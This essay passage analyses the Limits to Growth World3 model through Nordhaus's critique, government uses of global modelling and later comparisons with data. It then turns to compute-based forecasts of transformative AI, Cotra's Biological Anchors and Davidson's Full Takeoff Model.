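For the first 50 years, the single cut keeps pollution lower than steady progress of 2 percent a year does, but by the end of the century it does much worse. Only progress that keeps up with growth holds pollution down permanently. But the last row requires pollution per unit of output to fall by 95 percent over the century and to keep falling afterwards. The conclusion that catastrophe recedes indefinitely therefore depends on assuming that improvement never stops, just as the MIT conclusion depended on assuming that it stopped after one step.

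Cole and Curnow (1973), in *An evaluation of the world models*, also tested the models with different inputs. According to eoinaldo, the results were highly sensitive to the chosen parameters, and running a model backwards gave unrealistic figures for the past. A run that began in 1850 instead of 1900 showed a collapse in 1970.

Running backward is a severe test for any model with stocks that wear out. A stock that loses 10 percent a year going forward grows by about 11 percent a year going backward, so a small error in the starting value becomes a large one. A collapse in a forward run from 1850 is harder to excuse. It suggests that a modeler using the same equations in the 19th century would have predicted the collapse of a world that in fact kept growing.

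Robert Boyd had already tried a similar change on Forrester's model. His *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in *Science* in August 1972, added technology to World2 as a variable, with the effects that a technological optimist would expect. The collapse disappeared, so Forrester's equations could produce a pessimist's or an optimist's future, depending on the modeler's view of technology. The same month, *Nature* published a version by Oerlemans, Tellings and De Vries with added social feedback. Hecox cites it as an example of critics using equally plausible assumptions to reach considerably different conclusions. Allen (1975) reviewed two modifications of the world model in a RAND paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the model's case as a policy tool.

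### Nordhaus's four lethal conditions

The Sussex group added technical progress to World3 and found that the outcome changed. In 1992 Nordhaus used a model small enough to solve by hand to show which assumptions had produced the collapse in World3.

Nordhaus's model of the world economy produces output from labor, natural resources, land and capital. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution between these inputs. He calls an input *essential* if that elasticity is below one, in which case each unit of output needs some minimum amount of it, however much of the other inputs people use.

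For example, let *X* stand for labor and machines and *R* for the yearly flow of resources, and suppose that

output = 1 / (0.9/*X* + 0.1/*R*).

The elasticity here is one half. With *X* and *R* both equal to 1, output is 1. If only *X* rises, to 100, output rises to 9.2, and no further increase in *X* can take it past 10. With an elasticity of one there would be no such ceiling. If the flow of resources, *R*, falls by half, the ceiling falls to 5.

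Nordhaus found four "lethal conditions", each of which leads to stagnation, decline or collapse if technology does not improve. He argued that the MIT model met all of them.

| Condition | What it assumes | Long-run result without technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Essential resources | The economy cannot do without a resource that is running down | Output shrinks as fast as the flow of the resource |
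| Essential land | Food production cannot do without a fixed area of land | Output stops growing, and output per person falls as population grows |
| Malthusian population | Population grows faster when incomes rise | Incomes return to subsistence; if resources are also essential, population dwindles to extinction |
| Essential pollution | Each unit of output releases a fixed amount of a pollutant, and catastrophe follows above some level | Output reaches a ceiling, and output per person falls as population grows |

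The Malthusian condition fits World2 better than World3, for the reason given above about family size. Nordhaus illustrated the pollution condition with an example. Suppose doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be catastrophic, so that at most 600 billion tons of carbon can be added. If carbon stays in the air for about 120 years, nature removes 600 ÷ 120 = 5 billion tons a year at that level. About two thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year indefinitely. Emissions in 1992 were about 6 billion tons. If people could not reduce emissions per unit of output, world output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. Nordhaus added that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

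### The threshold for rising living standards

Nordhaus then reversed the result by changing two assumptions. He set the elasticity of substitution at one, so that no input is essential, and he let technology improve. The production equation becomes

*Y* = *H* × *L*^0.6 × *R*^0.1 × *T*^0.1 × *K*^0.2,

where *Y* is output, *H* the level of technology, *L* labor, *R* the flow of resources, *T* land and *K* capital. The exponents are each input's approximate share of income. An exponent of 0.6 means that 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent.

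To find out whether living standards rise, we replace each quantity with its growth rate. Technology improves at a rate *h* and population grows at a rate *n*. People use up a fixed fraction *μ* of the remaining resources each year, so the flow of resources shrinks at the rate *μ*. Land is fixed, and capital grows as fast as output. This gives

growth of output = *h* + 0.6*n* − 0.1*μ* + 0.2 × growth of output.

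Moving the last term to the left leaves 0.8 times the growth of output. Subtracting 0.8*n* from both sides then turns output into output per person:

0.8 × growth of output per person = *h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*μ*.

Living standards rise if *h* is greater than 0.2*n* + 0.1*μ*. Nordhaus took population growth of 1 percent a year and resource depletion of half a percent, so the threshold is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025,

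or a quarter of 1 percent a year. The historical rate of technical progress in developed countries had been about 1 to 2 percent, four to eight times as much.

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person | Output per person after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31% | 0.73 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.7 |

Even without technical progress, living standards in this model fall by only about a quarter in a century. Because no input is essential, the model produces nothing like World3's collapse. *The Limits to Growth* described a population that would double in 32 years, or growth of about 2.2 percent a year. At that less favorable rate, the threshold rises to about half a percent, still well below the historical rate.

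In his interview with Oltmans, Nordhaus had conceded that nobody could say for sure what rate of technical progress would make the system viable. His 1992 formula gave a rate, but the result depended on the elasticity he had assumed, and the formula left out pollution.

### Why testing the parameters could not reveal the omission

The MIT team had doubled the stock of resources, still found a collapse, and offered this as evidence that the conclusion was robust. In Nordhaus's equation, doubling the stock doubles the flow of resources in every year. This raises output once, by a factor of 2^(0.1/0.8), or about 9 percent, but does not change the growth rate. Without technical progress, the decline of 0.31 percent a year uses up the whole gain in 28 years.

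Doubling the stock of an essential input doubles the ceiling on output, but the ceiling then falls at the same rate as before. Doubling the safe level of pollution doubles the output that the world can sustain, but if the population grows by 1 percent a year, the gain per person is gone in only 70 years. Nordhaus compared such tests to pulling dead rabbits out of a hat that had held only dead rabbits.

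What they fail to test is the term *h*. A modeler who leaves technical progress out of the equation has

0.8 × growth of output per person = −0.2*n* − 0.1*μ*,

and the right-hand side is negative whenever population grows and resources run down. A Monte Carlo simulation over *n* and *μ* would therefore show living standards falling in every run, as with the town that had no engineers. World3 is more flexible than this one line, and Vermeulen and De Jongh did avert its collapse by adjusting three parameters. But they presumably did so by nearly stopping industrial growth, and no such adjustment gives the model continuing invention.

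In *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, a paper on a later global model by Argentina's Bariloche Foundation, Nordhaus (1975) had proposed a more demanding test. He suggested that modelers assign a joint probability distribution to all their parameters and calculate the resulting probability of each outcome. He doubted that this was practical for models with hundreds of parameters, which he called "simply too big to evaluate". He also criticized modelers for calling an assumption of no technical progress conservative. A pessimistic assumption is useful for planning only if the planner knows how unlikely it is, and Nordhaus asked how likely the world was to see no technical change for 50 years.

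That question shows the limit of his own proposal. Assigning probabilities to World2's existing parameters would not have raised it, because none of them represented technical progress. Someone first had to notice that the term was missing. With that term included, living standards in Nordhaus's model fall forever if *h* is slightly below the threshold and rise forever if it is slightly above.

### The modelers' defense: delay, cost and absolute scarcity

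The MIT team denied it had forgotten technology. MacNeil quotes the 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth*, which says the original model included health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. The team left recycling, pollution control and some other technologies for the user to switch on at a chosen date, because it did not think the whole world would adopt them automatically.

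In a reply printed in *Models of Doom*, the World3 team described technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed". It accused the Sussex group of treating technical change as free, purely beneficial and able to push back physical limits indefinitely. It also said that anyone who put "exponential technologies" into a model would naturally get exponential growth out.

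Delay is the strongest part of this defense. In the pollution example above, suppose people need 20 years to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and build it. Pollution rises by 80 percent in the meantime, and improvement of 3 percent a year then only holds it at the higher level. If serious damage begins at 50 percent above the starting level, the technology arrives too late to prevent it. Hecox thought the critics had not justified ignoring this lag in recognizing a problem, but he agreed with them that the MIT model contained no process of social adaptation.

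A second part of the defense concerns prices. Nordhaus complained that the people in Forrester's model behaved like lemmings and kept using a resource at the same rate as it ran out. In a market, a scarce metal becomes more expensive, so companies use less of it, recycle it or look for substitutes. But Nordhaus told Oltmans that this works only for things that someone can own, such as coal, ores and oil. Nobody owns the air, so nobody charges for polluting it, and governments have to act instead.

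Some of the Sussex group's expectations support the MIT team on this point. The group thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, and wrote that if it took longer, the world could turn to oil sands, oil shale and fuels made from coal. MacNeil points out that extracting such fuels has since done great environmental damage. Craig Sinclair, who wrote the book's chapter on environmentalism, argued that pollution was a matter for local action because precise global data did not exist. *The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, projected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by 2000, and eoinaldo notes that the actual figure was about 370.

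None of this repairs World3, because a modeler could have written a delayed and expensive response into the equations. The MIT team instead built its doubts about technology into the model's structure, where readers could not vary them. The Sussex group made the opposite assumption, that progress would continue without limit.

### An empirical question

Nordhaus did not claim to have proved that growth could continue. He wrote in 1992 that the argument "is ultimately an empirical matter" and that critics would have gone too far had they ruled out the pessimistic scenario. If any of his lethal conditions held, even perfectly working markets could not prevent decline, because "[a] price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

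The evidence he gathered was mixed. Output per hour in the US private economy grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.9 percent from 1973 to 1989, and some estimates attributed part of the slowdown to depletion. In the later period, output per hour rose by 6 percent a year in copper mining and 3.4 percent in coal mining, as new methods more than made up for any decline in the deposits. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 percent a year. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom eoinaldo quotes, estimated that technical change was perhaps 40 times larger than the adjustment that depletion required. Nordhaus's figures imply a similar ratio, since the depletion term in his threshold is only 0.0005 (0.05 percent) and historical progress of 1 to 2 percent is 20 to 40 times that.

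These comfortable margins depend on an elasticity of substitution of one. If resources are essential, output in the long run can grow no faster than technical progress minus the rate of depletion. With Nordhaus's own numbers, output per person then rises only if technical progress exceeds 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent a year. That is six times his threshold and in the middle of the historical range of 1 to 2 percent. The historical record of technical progress therefore cannot show whether output per person will keep rising without a measurement of how far labor and machines can replace natural resources.

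## How World3 was publicized, used by governments and checked against data

The first technical critiques of the MIT models appeared in August 1972, five months after *The Limits to Growth* went on sale. By then many people knew the book's warning, and few of its readers would have followed the later dispute over substitution and technical progress. Most people learned of World3 from the book, newspapers or, some years later, government reports.

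### The launch

The Italian management consultant Aurelio Peccei organized the Club of Rome in 1968. The Club wanted to use its modeling project to understand how the world's problems interacted and to bring them to the attention of the public and world leaders. OTA quotes a critic who said the Club had "hit on the idea of using a computer to advertise their cause".

The book came out on March 2, 1972, with an event at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. A member of the US Cabinet attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts*. Hecox notes that the immediate reaction came mainly from the popular press. *Disaster Postponed* (1972), an early review essay, cites an article by Alan Kneese and Ronald Ridker in the March 2 *Washington Post* and later pieces in *The Economist* and *Science*.

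Potomac Associates, a nonpartisan research organization, issued *Limits to Growth* through Universe Books. The copyright page lists a second printing before publication and a fifth by the end of 1972. The book eventually sold millions of copies. MasterResource, a blog hostile to it, puts the total at 9 million in 29 languages.

News coverage of the study emphasized the computer. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reprints the *New York Times* report, in which critics said the equations rested largely on opinion. Dennis Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. But the team had used data from those years to set the model's parameters, so the fit was not an independent test.

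### Two statements about prediction

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", and that the curves showed tendencies rather than exact values for any particular year. In the same book, they warned that growth "will certainly stop within the next century".

The two statements are partly compatible, because a modeler can be unsure when a curve will turn and still be confident that it will. But "certainly" is a claim about the world, and the disclaimer covers only the model's behavior. "Within the next century" is also a loose date, similar to the hundred years in the newspaper headline.

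Later accounts gave a much earlier date. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, found peer-reviewed journals, teaching materials for children and a 2002 United Nations Environment Programme report claiming that the book had predicted exhausted resources and collapse by 2000. MasterResource also says that the book calculated the exhaustion of oil, gas and other resources "by century's end".

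Turner attributes some of these claims to a table of mineral reserves in the book. One column showed how long each mineral would last if people found no more of it, and another showed much longer lifetimes if reserves were larger. Some critics quoted only the shorter lifetimes. The world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run in the book, so World3 was not refuted when no collapse had happened by then.

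### From World3 to the Global 2000 report

Governments took up global modeling within a few years, but mostly with models other than World3. When the Club previewed World3's results in Rio de Janeiro, the mostly Latin American audience objected that two thirds of the world's people already lived in crisis and that a global equilibrium would make existing inequalities permanent. In response, Argentina's Bariloche Foundation built a model meant to show that every region could meet its people's basic needs. OTA reports that the 1976 World Employment Conference in Geneva warmly received a version of the model and adopted "basic needs" as a major goal of development.

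The Club sponsored a more detailed successor, the World Integrated Model, which divided the world into ten regions. Its developers, led by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, presented it to scientists and gave selected experts the technical documentation before publishing a popular book in 1974. The American half of the team then demonstrated it to prime ministers and other officials in at least 18 countries. By 1982 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had their own version and planned to use its projections in their long-range strategic appraisal. The Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Mines had also used the model.

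The largest official study was *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked for a one-year study of probable changes in the world's population, resources and environment through the end of the century. The Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department led the work, which took three years. The task force combined the models that federal agencies already used for their own planning, partly to find out how good they were, and did not build a new world model.

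The report's evaluation of World2 and World3, by Jennifer Robinson, said the models were useful for clarifying long-term problems but "unsuitable as primary tools of analysis". The agencies' models had a different weakness, because nobody had designed them to work together:

| Subject | One part of the study | Another part |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates in poor countries | Fall because living standards keep improving | Food and income per person barely rise, and fall in some countries |
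| Price of wheat | Falls 0.6 percent a year | Rises 2.1 percent a year |
| Price of oil in the early 1980s | Constant | Rises 5 percent a year |
| Water | Irrigates crops | The same water supplies energy projects |

World3 was crude, but its equations made farms, mines and factories compete for one stock of capital. The agencies' models did not track capital this way. The task force acknowledged the problem and said nobody could assign a high probability to any of its specific numbers.

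It nevertheless published the firm conclusion that, if trends continued, the world in 2000 would be "more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically, and more vulnerable to disruption". The task force defended its findings as "qualitatively correct", partly because they broadly agreed with those of integrated global models.

That agreement was weak support, because models that share an assumption tend to agree on its consequences whether or not the assumption is true. When OTA compared the projections, it observed that the models predicted agricultural problems because they included agricultural limits, and energy problems because they included energy constraints.

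### The 1982 critique

OTA reviewed *Global 2000* together with World3, the World Integrated Model, the Bariloche model and a United Nations model of the world economy. It did not debate whether the government should use such models, since agencies already did. It thought global models could help officials assess where current trends and policies would lead, watch for early signs of trouble, compare alternative policies, and keep short-term and long-term plans consistent.

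It argued that the main advantage of a computer model over the vague ones in people's heads was that the modeler had to write down all the assumptions, which outsiders could then examine and correct. Outsiders could do this for World3 only once the technical volume came out in 1974.

The first limitation OTA listed was weak theory. No one adequately understood relationships such as the effect of economic conditions on birth rates, so modelers' own biases filled the gaps. The data were also poor. Estimates of China's population differed by as much as 14 percent, and estimates of Nigeria's ranged from 65 million to 85 million.

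Population was far easier to project than food prices. The population projections for 2000 that OTA compared ranged only from 5.8 to 6.5 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Projected increases in real food prices between 1970 and 2000 ranged from 13 to 422 percent. Population is more predictable over 25 years because most of the women who will have children in that time are already alive, whereas food prices depend on how farmers, buyers and governments respond.

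OTA set three conditions for using the models properly. Modelers should state their purposes, assumptions and theoretical biases. They should determine how uncertain each projection is and how much it changes with the assumptions. They should also separate forecasts of what is likely from what they think ought to happen. *The Limits to Growth* met these conditions only in part. It labeled its preference for stability as a value judgment but gave no numerical measure of uncertainty.

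Because no generally accepted test of realism existed, OTA called independent evaluation important. It described proposals for an independent or "quasi-public" institute, outside the agencies that relied on the models, to encourage "impartial, third-party validation". The institute could also run a global modeling forum patterned on Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Modelers would exchange ideas there and criticize one another's work. Under other proposals, agencies would list their models and share their data, and a new White House unit would bring long-range analysis into policy.

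### Attention and decisions

There is ample evidence that World3 and its successors attracted attention, including the sales, the Cabinet secretary's presence at the launch, the demonstrations for prime ministers and the presidential study. There is much less evidence that they changed what governments did.

The Geneva conference is perhaps the closest case of a global model influencing policy. It adopted a goal that a model had been designed to support, but a warm reception does not show that the model persuaded the delegates. The Joint Chiefs' use of the World Integrated Model shows that planners wanted its projections as one input, not that the projections changed their plans. *Global 2000* did say that decisions involving billion-dollar programs rested partly on projections, but it was referring to the agencies' own models of energy, food and population, which existed for other reasons.

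*Global 2000* also described agencies using projections as "weapons in the adversary process" to start and defend their programs. A model can be used this way without changing anyone's mind. A 1979 study of government foresight that OTA cites gave more ordinary reasons for models' lack of influence. By the time a model was ready, the officials who wanted it had often moved on or lost interest, and many who remained did not know how to use it.

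Governments did not adopt the book's main recommendation, a policy of ending growth in population and industry. Turner notes that the authors acknowledged this in 2004.

### Turner's comparison with 30 years of data

Few of World3's critics compared its output with later events. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, a Harvard master's thesis, says the closest they came was a bet. The economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that the price of five metals would not rise between 1980 and 1990, and Simon won. The bet did not test World3, which has no prices for individual metals, and no member of the MIT team took part.

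Turner, a scientist at Australia's national research agency, made the first full comparison. He compared three runs with data from 1970 to 2000 on the eight quantities plotted in the 1972 book. He excluded earlier years because the World3 team had calibrated the model on them. Where a quantity had no direct counterpart in the data, he used substitutes, such as literacy and electricity use for services, and carbon dioxide for pollution. For resources, he used high and low estimates of the world's original fuel supply.

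The table shows the percentage by which each run was above or below the data in 2000. "All technologies" is the run with every technical improvement, and "stabilized" is a run in which society also limits births and industrial growth.

| | Standard run | All technologies | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
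| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run was clearly the closest to the data. Turner concluded that this gave World3 "a degree of validation", because the model's parts are so interconnected that a serious flaw in one would have produced errors in many others. Branderhorst recounts that Turner repeated the comparison in 2012 and 2014 and again found that the world was following the standard run.

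The population figure shows a weakness in that argument, since connected parts of a model can hide each other's errors as well as reveal them. The standard run matched population exactly although its death rate was 40 percent too high, because its birth rate was also too high. In 2000 there were roughly 22 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people, so the population was growing by 13 per 1,000. Raising births by 15 percent and deaths by 40 percent gives 25.3 and 12.6, which leaves growth almost unchanged at 12.7 per 1,000.

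The match also provides little evidence about the collapse, because the equations that produce the collapse had little effect by 2000. In World3, obtaining resources takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then rises steeply, to 60 percent when a quarter remain. Even by Turner's low estimate, 76 percent of resources remained in 2000. Similarly, the model cuts life expectancy by 10 percent when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level, but by only about 0.2 percent at the 2000 level. The model would have matched the 1970 to 2000 data equally well even if both curves were completely wrong beyond the levels reached in 2000.

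Turner accepted much of this. He wrote that full confirmation would require either a collapse or good evidence, in advance, that the model's thresholds and damage curves were accurate. He also called the exercise as much a test of the scenarios as of the model. As a test of the scenarios, it showed that the world had not adopted the stabilizing policies or improved its technology as quickly as the optimistic run assumed.

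### Why a simple trend is the right rival

World3's distinctive claim is that growth will turn into decline. To test that claim, a researcher has to compare the model with a rival that has no decline in it, such as a continued trend. The data should shift opinion only as far as one account predicts them better than the other:

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if World3 is right ÷ chance of the data if the trend is right).

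Suppose a reader in 1972 thought a continued trend four times as likely as World3's account. If both fit the next 30 years of data equally well, the fraction in parentheses is one, and the reader should still think the trend four times as likely in 2000.

Even a very crude trend would have predicted population well. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people and was adding about 75 million a year. A forecaster who added 75 million every year would have expected 5.95 billion in 2000, within 3 percent of the actual figure. That straight line keeps rising through 2100, whereas population in the standard run collapses in the middle of the century. Similarly, Heath and colleagues say an ordinary exponential curve would match both population and industrial output per person to date.

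Besides their Monte Carlo runs, Heath and colleagues compared the standard run with data from 1970 to 2016 for six quantities. Food and industrial output per person matched well, although they used economic output as a stand-in for industrial output, and it began to exceed the model's figure in the last few years. Birth and death rates were lower than in the run, and population was about 11 percent higher. The fraction of resources remaining was well above the model's, which matters most because the standard run collapses when resources run down. They concluded that only an actual collapse could begin to validate the run, and that a real collapse would probably look different from the modeled one.

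### The 2020 comparison

Branderhorst used the 2004 version of World3, which the team had last recalibrated to data up to about 1990. She compared data on ten quantities with four runs of the model: the standard run, one with doubled resources, one with very rapid technical progress, and a stabilized run. The two new quantities were human welfare, based on the UN's Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, a measure of the demands people make on nature.

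She called a run a closest fit if it came nearer to the data than the others and stayed within margins of 20 percent for the value and 50 percent for the rate of change. Runs could tie. The technology run was a closest fit seven times, the doubled-resources run six, the standard run four and the stabilized run three. For two quantities, no run qualified. Unlike in Turner's work, the standard run did not stand out.

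The values were mostly within her margin in all four runs, but the rates of change often were not. By the mid-2010s, food per person had begun to fall in every run, while in the data it was still rising. Death rates had stopped falling in the runs but not in the world. Industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in the standard run but not in the data. These quantities are the most informative part of the comparison because the runs had started to depart from past trends, and so far continuing those trends has matched the data better than the runs have.

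Branderhorst described her results as preliminary. The runs separate clearly only after 2020, and she wrote that a few more years of data could overturn the ranking. Of her two best-fitting runs, the one with doubled resources collapses because of pollution, while the technology run has only a moderate decline.

### Recalibrating the model

In 2015, another team, led by Roberto Pasqualino, adjusted World3 to fit data for 1995 to 2012, starting from the run with doubled resources. Guliyeva and colleagues report that services had grown much faster than in that run and that better farming methods had raised food production with less damage to the land. These adaptive responses eased some of the pressures that drive collapse in the model.

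Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model more extensively, adjusting 35 parameters to fit eight sets of data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still ended in overshoot and collapse. Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the collapse comes "in the coming decade", between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion. Guliyeva and colleagues instead describe the result as a collapse fifty years later than in the original standard run. The two accounts are hard to reconcile.

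A close fit was to be expected, since the team chose the parameters to produce one. The exercise shows that the model's equations can fit data up to the 2020s and still produce a collapse. It does not test those equations against others, such as ones with continuing technical progress. The result is easier to check than the original book's because its window closes in 2030. But Nebel's team cautioned that the model's relationships come from an age of growth and might change once decline began.

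### Patterns of behavior

Turner and Branderhorst both stress that the MIT team built World3 to show patterns of behavior, not to predict values. Branderhorst answers critics who found the model too sensitive by arguing that sensitivity prevents precise forecasts, but that a sensitive model may still correctly describe what happens when growth nears a limit. She adds that when Turner reran the model with the critics' altered settings in 2013, it still produced overshoot and collapse. That conflicts with Vermeulen and De Jongh's finding that changing three parameters by 10 percent averted population collapse.

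The defense is fair against anyone who judged World3 by a collapse in 2000 that it never showed. It also weakens the defenders' own case, because if the yearly values were never the point, a close match with them is not strong evidence for the model. Yet in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Branderhorst, now writing as Gaya Herrington, called the match "a testament to the accuracy of World3". The pattern needs testing instead, and that requires data from after the turning point.

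### How a thesis became a headline

Herrington's findings appeared in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in November 2020 and drew little notice outside the field until they went viral the following summer. In the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022), she recalls learning of this from a friend, who jokingly accused her of "announcing the end of the world". US outlets ran headlines saying she had proved that society was on the brink of collapse, and British outlets repeated them. Articles naming her then appeared in Swedish, Greek, Chinese and Sinhala.

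She objected that the headlines simplified her message and treated a warning from 1972 as a new discovery. They also left out the run that most often fit her data best, which has no collapse. But her own summary had gone further than her data when she wrote that people could expect economic growth to halt within two decades. That claim follows from the model's equations, not from their fit to past data. The summary's title also described World3 as the model that "forecast global collapse", although its developers had disclaimed exact prediction.

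The recalibration by Nebel's team reached the public in a similar way. The investment writer Joachim Klement discussed it in his newsletter, and Andrew Curry, who works on futures studies, then wrote about Klement's account for Resilience. Curry repeated the researchers' caution about how the model might behave in decline, but the article's headline, "Limits to Growth was right about collapse", used the past tense for an event that the researchers expected between 2024 and 2030.

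## Forecasting AI from computing power: Biological Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

The World3 team wanted to know when a growing economy would run into a limit. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates when AI developers will have enough computation to train a transformative AI (TAI), which is a question of the same mathematical kind. By "transformative" she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, raising growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. She discusses this definition in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

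Her draft report, usually called Biological Anchors, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Three years later her colleague Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. His Full Takeoff Model brought the date forward to the early 2040s. Both dates now look too late, and data gathered since 2020 show which inputs were wrong.

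### Six estimates of the computation needed

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used biology for reference points, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10^24 operations. Cotra thought machines would learn much less efficiently than children, so she multiplied this total by a thousand.

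The largest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. She also assumed that each had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations.

She put most weight on three estimates that assume a neural network on the scale of the human brain or somewhat larger. For these she used the formula

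training computation = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples.

The number of examples rises with the size of the network, at a rate she extrapolated from existing systems. The length of an example was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. If an AI can learn nearly everything by predicting the next word, short examples are enough. If it has to learn how to pick up new skills, an ability evolution selected for in animals over whole generations, each example might last a year.

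Cotra worked out a smaller case, an AI that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. Each example lasts an hour, the network performs 10^11 operations a second, and it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 examples:

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With examples of one minute, it would have cost a sixtieth as much.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
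|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome: examples of a year or more, but a network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | No estimate | 10% |

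The lifetime figure is ten times higher than the calculation above implies because Cotra cut off the low end of every estimate. She reasoned that if companies had already used enough computation to train a transformative model, somebody would have built one. The weights are her own judgments. She gave an 80 percent chance that the year-long examples, or something needing less computation, would work, but could see how someone else might put the chance at a third.

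### Twenty powers of ten and one median

Cotra then projected three trends to find when a developer could afford the required computation. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed at about the same pace. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to about $200 billion, then grow by 3 percent a year. Once spending growth had slowed, effective compute would grow by 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.03, or about 1.8 times a year, which is tenfold every four years.

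With the same arithmetic, an enormous uncertainty about computation produces a much smaller uncertainty about dates. According to Davidson, Cotra's projections give 2043 if the requirement is 10^33 operations, 2050 if it is 10^36 and 2062 if it is 10^39, so a millionfold error in the requirement moves the date by 19 years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined range of requirements in the report covers more than 20 powers of ten. Readers mostly saw the forecast as three dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a summary for general readers, gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Later accounts put the median at 2050 or 2053.

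Cotra's wide range of dates reflected uncertainty about how much compute would be required, but not about how fast effective compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that the model treated price declines and algorithmic progress as single fixed values. Cotra did supply separate conservative and aggressive projections, but within each one the spread of dates reflected only her uncertainty about the anchors. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a millionfold error in the requirement would move the date by only six years, and every date would be much sooner.

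David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to its "ecumenical" treatment of the rival estimates (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Astral Codex Ten reports that mixing the estimates made little difference to the median, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days gives nearly the same result. The evolution anchor, which drew a lot of ridicule for including worms, had little influence on the median.

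In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She had come to think that AI would not need to do almost everything a remote worker does, because an AI that could automate most AI research could speed up its own development and reach the rest soon afterwards. She also thought that automating this research might not require an AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people do, which made it more plausible that training on short examples would be enough.

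### The loop in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built this kind of acceleration into his equations. He measured AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could "readily" automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year. He defined takeoff as the time it takes for this share to rise from 20 percent to 100 percent.

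Full automation is a stricter standard than Cotra's, so Davidson raised her requirements tenfold, which gave a best guess of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He then estimated how much less computation would automate 20 percent of tasks. Among people, a brain 10 percent larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this "heroically" and got a gap of about two powers of ten or less. The language model GPT-3 took 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and the improvement suggested to him that going from 20 percent to full automation would take about two such jumps, or five powers of ten. If the last tasks require long training examples, the gap would be larger still. He settled on four powers of ten, with anything from one to eight plausible, so his best guess for 20 percent automation was 10^32 operations.

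At each step, the model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, the operations a dollar buys and the dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. It uses the result to calculate the share of tasks AI can perform. AI then works alongside people to improve algorithms, design chips and produce everything else, which raises all three quantities for the next step.

How much AI helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which raises output at least

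1 / (1 − *x*) times.

If there are so many AIs that their tasks are no constraint at all, the human tasks still limit output. Under Davidson's best guess, which corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds, the most that output can rise is

1 / (1 − *x*)^3 times.

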